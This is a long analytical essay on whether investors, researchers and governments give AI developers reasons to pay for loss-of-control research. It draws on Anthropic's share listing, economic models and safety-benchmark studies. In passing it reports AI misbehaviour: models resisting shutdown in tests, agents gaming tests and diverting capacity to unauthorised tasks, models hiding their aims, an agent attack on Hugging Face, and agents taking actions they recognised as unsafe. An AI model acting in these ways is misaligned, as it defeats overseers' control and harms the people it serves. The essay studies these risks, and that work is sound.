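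The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* argues that the shares would also become worthless if AI went extremely well, because money would no longer matter. That is less certain, since a stake in the most important company in a very rich economy could be worth a lot. But investors who accept the argument should value the shares only for what they would pay in outcomes between the two extremes.

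### A capped loss and an uncapped gain

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they paid for their shares but does not cap their gains. This weakens their demand for safety, even when a failure would be survivable.

Suppose a developer has raised $100 from an investor and can choose between two plans. The careful plan turns the $100 into $130 for certain. The careless plan has a 90% chance of turning it into $150 and a 10% chance that the company collapses after doing $500 of damage to other people.

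| Plan | Investor's average result | Average result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $130 | $130 |
| Careless | $135 | $85 |

The investor prefers the careless plan because somebody else bears the $500. Abolishing limited liability would change his mind by making him pay it himself. But it would also make it much harder to raise money for useful projects, because few people would buy shares in a large company if one accident could cost them their homes.

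Lenders have more reason to be cautious, because they would not share in the extra profit if the careless plan succeeded. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's junior debt, which the company repays after its other debts, yields about 8.5 per cent. A lender who provided the $100 for a year at that rate would get $108.50 under the careful plan and an average of about $98 under the careless one, assuming it recovered nothing after a collapse. A developer that relied on ordinary loans would therefore face more pressure to avoid survivable disasters. However, Anthropic also raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the holders of those notes benefit if the company takes a gamble that pays off.

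### Whether interest rates reveal what investors expect

Extinction affects whether an investor should save at all, even though it cancels out when he compares two assets. Someone who expects to die next year has little reason to put money aside. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People would want to spend more now if they expected AI to kill them. They would also do so if they expected it to make them rich, because they would need their savings less later. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer savers a higher interest rate.

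In a standard economic model, the relationship is roughly

r = t + d + c × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, t is people's impatience, d is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The remaining term, c, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With logarithmic utility, c is 1.

| What people expect | Interest rate after inflation |
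|---|---|
| No danger and growth of 1% a year | 2% |
| A 10% chance of extinction over ten years and growth of 1% a year | About 3% |
| A 1% chance of extinction over ten years and growth of 1% a year | About 2.1% |
| No danger and growth of 30% a year | 31% |

These figures assume that t is 1 per cent and c is 1. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in early 2023, long-term rates were low. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth in the following few decades. They also presented evidence that rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

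A small extinction risk would be hard to detect in interest rates. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over a decade would raise rates by only about 0.1 percentage points, and they can move that much in a day on ordinary economic news. Jones's main estimate, which also starts from a 1 per cent risk, suggests that a risk of this size would still justify a great deal of research.

A few investors who correctly foresaw extinction might also have little influence on rates. An investor could bet on higher rates by borrowing bonds and selling them, but he would profit only if other investors came to agree with him early enough for him to spend the money. Otherwise, his best option would be to borrow money and spend it, and banks limit how much one person can borrow.

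AI could also move interest rates for reasons unrelated to extinction or explosive growth. Workers who fear losing their jobs might save more, which would lower rates, while companies borrowing to build data centres would raise them. So rates are better evidence against a widespread belief in imminent upheaval than evidence of how likely such upheaval is.

If rates did include a premium for extinction, diversified owners would have a strong financial reason to pay for safety. An asset that pays $4 a year for ever is worth $100 at an interest rate of 4 per cent. If research permanently lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and the rate fell to 3.9 per cent, the asset would be worth about $102.60. A fund with $1 trillion of such assets would gain about $26 billion, enough for it to pay for a large research programme by itself.

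This is the best case for the investors' reply, but it requires other investors to recognise both the danger and the success of the research. If interest rates don't already include a premium for the danger, reducing the danger won't lower them. If nobody can verify that a technique works, the fund could pay for it, make everyone safer, and see no change in the value of its assets. The fund's manager also earns only a small fee on any gain, so he may want it less than his clients do.

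### What buyers of Anthropic's shares did

Anthropic's offering shows how investors responded after a developer told them about these dangers. Of the 335 pages in its October prospectus, 93 covered risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News counts 38 such pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which listed in June. Anthropic's risk section had grown to 97 pages by the time the company set its price, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

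Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company were concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that the sentence applies to systems developed or operated without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests. It warned that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

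Much of this section explains how such events could hurt the company, which is a natural emphasis in a prospectus. For example, Boston 25 News quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The passage lists safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational damage as consequences, all of which a company can survive. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

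Investors still wanted the shares. By the fourth day of the sales campaign, they had ordered about six times as many as were available, NDTV Profit reports. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price.

The investors could have paid the same price while believing that extinction was quite likely, because selling the shares and buying something else would not have protected them. Their orders show only that they expected the shares to do well if everybody survived, not that they had considered the risk of extinction and judged it small.

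The first-day rise is even weaker evidence. Ro cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that newly listed shares rise by an average of about 19 per cent on their first day. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) cites Altman as saying that demand for AI shares also exceeded supply by a wide margin. Altman has an interest in that being true, since OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027.

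Within days the shares had fallen below the offer price, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Investors were more likely nervous about AI profits in general than newly worried about the danger. Stan notes that the main American share indexes had reached seven-month lows on the day of the listing. If the first day's rise were a sign that investors thought the danger small, the fall would have to be a sign that they had changed their minds within days.

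The offering suggests that investors will accept some visible spending on safety. Anthropic told them that it had limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, possibly losing revenue. It had also chosen not to develop image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors might have paid more for a company that had chosen differently, but the offering still succeeded.

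Investors were also paying for faster progress. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it couldn't do this. In the risk section, Anthropic warned that the same process might outpace its ability to evaluate new models. A shareholder who wants the plan to succeed has reason to want enough safety research to prevent an embarrassing failure, but not so much that Anthropic falls behind a rival.

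### Investors who price a disaster correctly

Even investors who judged the danger perfectly might invest too much in AI. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, shows this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) with an economic model of disasters that humanity survives. The views in the paper are his own.

The firms in Pinter's model hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent uses part of its capacity for the work its owner wants and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, and chooses how much capacity to divert, b, to maximise

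m × profit from the remaining capacity + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion falls. The last variable, m, is the share of profits that firms expect to keep after allowing for a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. The chance of a common loss is

1 − e^(−ξ × X)

where X is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If ξ is 0.5 and agents divert 11.4 per cent of one unit of capacity, the chance is about 5.5 per cent.

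Prices partly limit diversion by the agents. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI and hire fewer workers, so wages fall. Useful AI work then earns more, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. The danger of a common loss has the opposite effect because it lowers the profits that firms expect to keep but not the agents' test scores. If agents expect a lot of diversion, useful work becomes less attractive and they divert more themselves. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion under the same conditions.

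Owners decide how much AI capacity to install before any of this happens. They can buy and sell claims that pay out only if the disaster happens or only if it does not, so the market puts a price on it. But each owner is too small to change wages or the level of danger, and treats both as fixed. When they all install more capacity, they overlook three effects:

- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
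- The greater danger lowers the profits that firms expect to keep, which encourages still more diversion.
- The additional diversion makes the disaster itself more likely.

In Pinter's main example, owners stop investing when another unit of capacity takes 0.200 units of well-being to add and brings them 0.200 in return. Society gets only 0.141 from that unit. The best level of capacity for society is about 14 per cent lower than owners choose.

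Share prices in this model carry very little information about the danger. Suppose the disaster halves everyone's income. A share that would have paid $100 then pays $50, but with logarithmic utility each dollar is worth twice as much to a person with half the income, so he values the payment just as highly. For a given amount of investment, the total value of shares is therefore the same whether the disaster is very unlikely or almost certain. Other assumptions about how people value money could change this result, but it is a further reason not to infer from Anthropic's share price that investors felt safe.

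The firms in Pinter's model use AI agents, whereas a frontier developer builds the AI models behind them. The comparison still seems fair, because an investor deciding whether to buy a developer's shares also takes the overall danger as given. Pinter's model does not cover extinction, because it measures the harm from a disaster by ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the share of income that people keep, and this becomes infinite if they keep nothing.

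In Pinter's model, owners can pay for checks that make it harder for agents to profit from cheating. They do not always buy too few, so the results on safety spending are less simple than the market argument implies. If all firms check more, useful production and wages rise, and each owner gains less than expected. But moving a little money from AI capacity to checking raises welfare if all firms do it together, which is close to what supporters of loss-of-control research usually ask for.

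Investment can also be too low in some parts of the economy. In an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, expanding AI in the device industry makes software scarcer and more valuable. The software agents then do more useful work, and total diversion falls. Taxing AI capacity in one industry raises welfare in this example, but taxing it in the other lowers welfare. A small equal tax on both raised welfare in all 27 versions that Pinter tried, which gives some support to a general tax on AI chips like the one Jones considers.

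Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios implied 68 and 83 per cent. These answers help check how the model behaves, but they are weak evidence about the real danger.

### Who can tell Anthropic what to do

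Investors who wanted more loss-of-control research would struggle to make Anthropic fund it, because the company's five classes of shares separate voting rights from rights to profits. The table combines descriptions from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Financial Express and thezvi.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
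| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Special matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the seven founders vote among themselves on how to use their 50.1 per cent, so any four of them can decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that their votes also cover shareholder proposals in general. Four founders could therefore defeat a proposal to double spending on loss-of-control research, even if every pension fund backed it. They could also defeat a proposal to cut that spending and release models faster.

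Shareholder pressure can be worth listening to. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. For years the company had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders were worried about a harm that parents and courts could see, which gave them a financial argument as well as a moral one.

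The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors and can remove them, but it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. It could still matter a great deal if the founders disagreed among themselves or left. Their controlling share starts to expire when no more than two of them or their successors remain.

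Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This helps directors who want to delay a dangerous model, because they can defend a decision that costs shareholders money. But it does not set a level of spending on research, and directors who thought faster progress would benefit humanity could use the same freedom to speed up development. Axios expected some investors to pay less for the shares because of this status.

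On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure. But according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus shows that Anthropic still does not intend to slow down alone. The founders have enough votes to keep Amodei's promise even if every other shareholder objects, so whether they keep it will depend mostly on what they want.

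Investors keep some influence over Anthropic under any share structure, because it may need more of their money. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the November share sales brought in roughly another $105 billion. NDTV Profit puts its long-term commitments to buy computing capacity at about $518 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must cover the difference from revenue or by raising more money. A long pause would make both harder, so investors' influence will usually favour growth, unless they come to think that a survivable disaster threatens their returns more than a pause would.

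## Reputation with talent and governments

### Two more groups a developer has to please

The third common reply to the market argument is that researchers and governments favour companies they trust. Even a well-funded developer needs researchers to build its models and governments that will let it sell them. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they can choose where to work. Governments choose which companies get contracts and how strictly to regulate them. If published safety research earns the trust of these groups, a developer has a private reason to pay for it.

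Founders and investors who pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe share the benefit with everyone else, but only their company gains the reputation for doing so. A careless rival can benefit from the lower risk without paying for it and still lose its best researchers to that company. The reputation argument therefore partly avoids the premise that the harm falls on everyone.

By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spends $540 million to $780 million a year on safety compute. It had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so the resulting reputation would cover that spending if it were worth $100,000 to $150,000 per employee per year in lower pay, faster hiring or fewer departures. That is plausible in an industry that pays some researchers millions of dollars a year, but a company might be able to earn the same reputation for much less.

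### When an action proves something

Any company can claim to be careful. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how an action can be more convincing than a claim. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Studying for y years costs the less able worker y and the able worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has studied for at least y* years and 1 to everyone else.

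A less able worker would gain 1 by qualifying, so he does not bother if y* is above 1. An able worker qualifies as long as y* is below 2. If the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only able workers qualify. Their education is a costly signal, an action that people believe because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the quality it signals.

For an AI developer, the condition is

cost to a careful company < value of being trusted < cost to a careless company

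Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to an AI company. If publishing safety papers costs any company $40 million, careful and careless companies will both publish, so the papers won't show which companies are careful. Admitting independent inspectors might cost a careful company $40 million in staff time and a careless one $150 million, because the careless company would first have to fix whatever the inspectors would find, so only the careful company would invite them. The table applies this test to things developers do.

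| Action | Extra cost to a careless company | Strength as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a voluntary accord | Almost none unless somebody checks | Weak |
| Publishing a good score on a safety test | Little if more capable models score well anyway | Weak |
| Publishing research on how its own models deceive | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits | Moderate |
| Holding back a model that is ready to sell | Revenue it would see no reason to give up | Fairly strong |
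| Admitting evaluators who can publish without its approval | A bad report, or the cost of avoiding one | Strong |

In Spence's example, education works as a signal even though it makes workers no better at the job. A developer could similarly buy a convincing signal of care that does nothing to keep its models under control. It would then have no reason to spend more than the signal requires, because the people it wants to convince would already trust it.

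### What researchers can see

Researchers can judge a developer better than customers can because they understand the work, and those inside the company may know whether the safety team gets the computing power it was promised. In the earlier example of two accounting agents, no customer could tell the obedient agent from the one hiding its aims, though an employee might at least know that nobody had checked. Researchers can therefore reward some work that customers and governments would overlook, such as building deceptive models to study them.

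Safety has clearly affected where some AI lab staff work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get compute. He joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's reputation for safety also drew Jacob Coxon, who moved there from OpenAI in 2026, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

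A few cases do not show how much pay researchers in general would give up to work for a safer developer. Developers do not publish the offers that candidates turn down, so it is hard to tell whether candidates chose an employer for its safety, its interesting work or its valuable shares.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore helped it hire someone to make its models more capable. Such hiring is a good commercial reason to have that reputation, but it could speed up the development that loss-of-control researchers are trying to keep pace with.

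Employees have a lot of power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. They were defending the company's leadership and, in many cases, the value of their shares. No comparable group has threatened to leave a frontier developer unless it spent more on loss-of-control research.

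### The employees' letter

The nearest thing to collective pressure for safety came in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. By the day after publication, 1,224 people had signed, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

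The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment.

The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the means to slow down later if necessary, not the immediate slowdown that the headline suggested. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagreed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning for it to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped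 they would not become excessive.

The letter is good evidence that many employees are worried, including some whom developers would find hardest to replace. It is weaker evidence that they or their employers would make sacrifices to act on those concerns. Signing carried little risk at OpenAI and Anthropic once senior leaders had signed too, and the signatories did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. A careless company could also support the request, since it would not have to slow down until somebody built and used the tools.

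They addressed their letter to the government because, they wrote, every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Pressure from employees could still raise a company's research budget without slowing the company much, but they requested nothing about budgets in the letter.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the AI industry. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

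Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He said the risk from current models was low, but he worried about much more capable systems that might emerge when AI improves itself.

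Some people suspected a publicity stunt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful before the company's share listing. State of AI finds this unlikely because no bank preparing a listing would want its client's alignment lead to announce that there was no plan. Coxon's departure also passes Spence's test fairly well, because giving up a career in AI would be a large sacrifice to make for attention.

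Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger, and Hubinger's 10 per cent is a considered guess at a figure other serious researchers would put far lower. But Hubinger's reply is useful evidence about verification. Anthropic has one of the strongest reputations for safety in the industry, yet a senior researcher there did not think the company knew how to solve the hardest part of the problem. A company can therefore have a good reputation for safety despite a large gap in the research.

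### Whether departures changed research budgets

There is little sign that resignations have made developers spend more on loss-of-control research. Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research compute for safety comes from a week in July, so it cannot reflect Coxon's resignation. Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and invited in outside evaluators four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have prompted him, but the employees' letter and the attack on Hugging Face had already given him reasons to write the essay. He did not commit Anthropic to a larger research budget.

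OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in 2024 after the team's co-leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company, and it moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, so some of the research may not have been lost, but OpenAI lost two people who could argue for it internally.

Resignations can weaken the pressure on an employer. If the researchers most worried about loss of control leave first, those who stay will be less likely to object to the next decision. State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". An employer that replaces such people with less worried ones may find hiring a little harder but face much less objection from its staff.

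Researchers who stay can also threaten to leave, and a developer may raise its safety budget to keep them without the public ever hearing about it. Talent may therefore have influence even without visible effects, but the argument that it does currently rests more on plausible motives than on measured spending.

### An accord that everybody could sign

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

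- Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, and ensure that they did not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team would check that these controls worked.
- An independent auditor or evaluator would check them too.
- An independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

The first promise is directly about loss of control, and a company that kept all four would probably have caught some of 2026's precursor incidents sooner. But the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It also has no common testing method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can largely decide what counts as keeping its promises.

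A careless company would risk little by signing the accord. It might be embarrassed if a journalist later discovered that it had held no audits, but a place at the White House would outweigh that. Because the best-known American developers all signed, a signature does not help anyone tell them apart. The accord would be a better signal if the auditors used the same tests and published their reports, since a careless company would then have more to lose by joining.

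A developer gets no regulatory benefit from improving its record if it expects light rules either way. One argument for building a good reputation is that governments give lighter rules to companies they trust. But the White House treated all six companies alike, including OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

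The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. If that happened, a company that already had good controls would spend less to comply than its rivals. This gives developers some reason to invest early, but mainly in controls an auditor can check.

### When a government punishes a developer's principles

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a reputation for caution can also be expensive. In late February 2026 the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its tools in certain offensive operations. The president also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer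 relationships* (2026). The company challenged the label in court and by late October had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The direct loss was small, since government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic was more concerned that the government's attitude would put off commercial customers, business partners and investors.

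The government can also reach those customers directly. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic's principles are less clearly a cause here, because a government might restrict models with strong hacking abilities no matter who built them.

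*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company said it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is strong evidence that it held the principles at stake, since a company that was only pretending would probably have dropped them. The refusal showed that Anthropic would restrict what customers do with its models even when a powerful one objected, but not that it could keep those models under control. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a promise much more relevant to loss of control.

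The dispute is also weak evidence that governments dislike loss-of-control research. An army has good reason to want an AI system that obeys its orders and cannot disable the tools used to monitor it. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's limits on use, and the White House objected to the supplier's politics. A developer could avoid both disputes by continuing the research and keeping quiet about policy. The research might then become easier to sell to the government, but the public might lose a well-informed advocate for regulation.

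The dispute does undermine the idea that a safety reputation is a dependable asset. Loss-of-control research may take ten years to produce results, during which a company could face several governments with different views. If a friendly government would reward the company's reputation with $1 billion of business and a hostile one would cost it $1 billion, the company would expect to gain only if it thought a friendly government was more likely.

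### Which research a reputation pays for

Even a friendly audience can reward a developer only for the safety work it sees. Suppose a published safety test is worth twice its cost to society, and the developer recovers 60 per cent of that value through its reputation. It gets back $1.20 for every dollar spent, so it funds the test. Research into whether models hide their aims might be worth 20 times its cost. But if outsiders understand so little of it that the developer recovers only 3 per cent of the value, the developer gets back 60 cents for every dollar and does not fund the research.

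Published tests are also easy to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each model, measured anything other than general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in ability as progress on safety, and identified public relations as one cause, especially when a company is under pressure from the public or regulators.

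The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into the single score that best captured how the models differed, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

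| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not seeking power in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46% |
| Not just agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −67% |
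| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, which it wanted to do anyway, and then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety.

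Companies have a commercial reason to raise their scores on benchmarks that correlate highly with capability, so those scores reveal little about how much a company cares about safety. These benchmarks can still be useful, because people are better off with models that avoid misconceptions, even if larger models do so automatically. The benchmarks closest to loss of control had negative correlations, which means that more capable models sought power more and resisted attacks less. A company choosing what to advertise would prefer the benchmarks with the highest correlations.

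### What happened to safety scores after 2024

Later studies found further problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. Its main score rewards finding unsafe records without raising too many false alarms, but gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. If a model answers "unsafe" every time, its score is

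2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of records that are unsafe. With π at 52.7 per cent, that comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results did worse than this, although all of them could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records and still scored only 0.702.

The benchmarks also ranked the models' safety differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge it came last at recognising safe records, getting only 4 per cent of them right. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the tasks, since an agent that fails at a harmful task gets credit for safety even if it tried. Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so different rankings are expected and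 don't make any benchmark invalid. But a developer that can choose which score to report can pick one that makes its model look safe.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind in 2024 for using a closely related score, but companies still report such scores.

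*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes that agents in several of them recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A model like that could do well on a test of ethical knowledge and give its developer a good reputation among people who read only the score.

Experts can recognize the problems with many of these scores, and researchers were the ones who exposed them. A reputation among researchers should therefore direct money to better work than a reputation among officials or the public. But experts can judge only what a company publishes or lets them examine.

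### An industry that suffers together

Each developer has so far built its own reputation, but the public may not distinguish between developers after a serious accident. Anthropic has warned its investors of this. If the warning is right, careful developers have a reason to pay to make careless ones safer.

Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and an accident at any of them would reduce the value of all five by 10 per cent. An inspection scheme that made such an accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $1 billion to each developer and $5 billion to all five together. If it cost $2 billion, none of them would pay for it alone, but each would gain if all five contributed $400 million.

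American nuclear operators did something like this after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every utility that ran a nuclear plant joined. The institute sent teams of experienced engineers, some from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The utilities' chief executives saw how their plants compared, so a poor grade was embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the scheme *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at one plant could have closed them all.

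The institute kept its inspection reports confidential, which encouraged operators to be frank. It also meant that the scheme relied on checks by other operators, who knew what to look for, rather than on customers or voters being able to recognise a safe plant. But confidentiality can also protect an industry from deserved criticism, since companies that all suffer from bad news share an interest in hiding it.

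American plants became much more reliable over the next two decades. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. The two worked best together, as they did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the utility to change its leadership, and the top executives left.

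Some of the conditions that helped the nuclear operators also hold for AI. Three Mile Island was frightening enough to change behaviour, but the industry survived it. The attack on Hugging Face was similar on a smaller scale, and the employees' letter, Amodei's essay and the White House accord all followed within three months. AI also has few frontier developers. Gold reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body, and that Altman and Musk support the idea. The meetings promised in the accord could be a first step towards mutual inspection.

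Competition is a larger obstacle. Most American utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so engineers could show their plants' mistakes to visitors from other utilities without helping them take customers. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods. They would probably need outside inspectors who could keep secrets, and even then each would worry about what the others might learn.

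Membership is also harder to enforce because an AI developer can train models in another country, while a utility can't hide a reactor or move it abroad. Foreign competitors may refuse to join. Nuclear operators faced a version of this problem when the 1986 Chernobyl disaster damaged the industry's reputation worldwide, and they founded an international association in response in 1989.

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The export restrictions in June showed that the government can take a model off the market, but the government has no inspectors who regularly visit developers and no agreed standard for deciding when to act. A developer that ignored its peers could reasonably expect to stay in business.

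The nuclear inspectors also had decades of experience, much of it from the navy's reactors, and could usually recognise good practice. AI inspectors could check that monitors were running and that staff responded to alerts, which would have helped in July. But they cannot yet reliably tell whether a model is hiding its aims, so developers could inspect one another carefully and still miss the most important failure.
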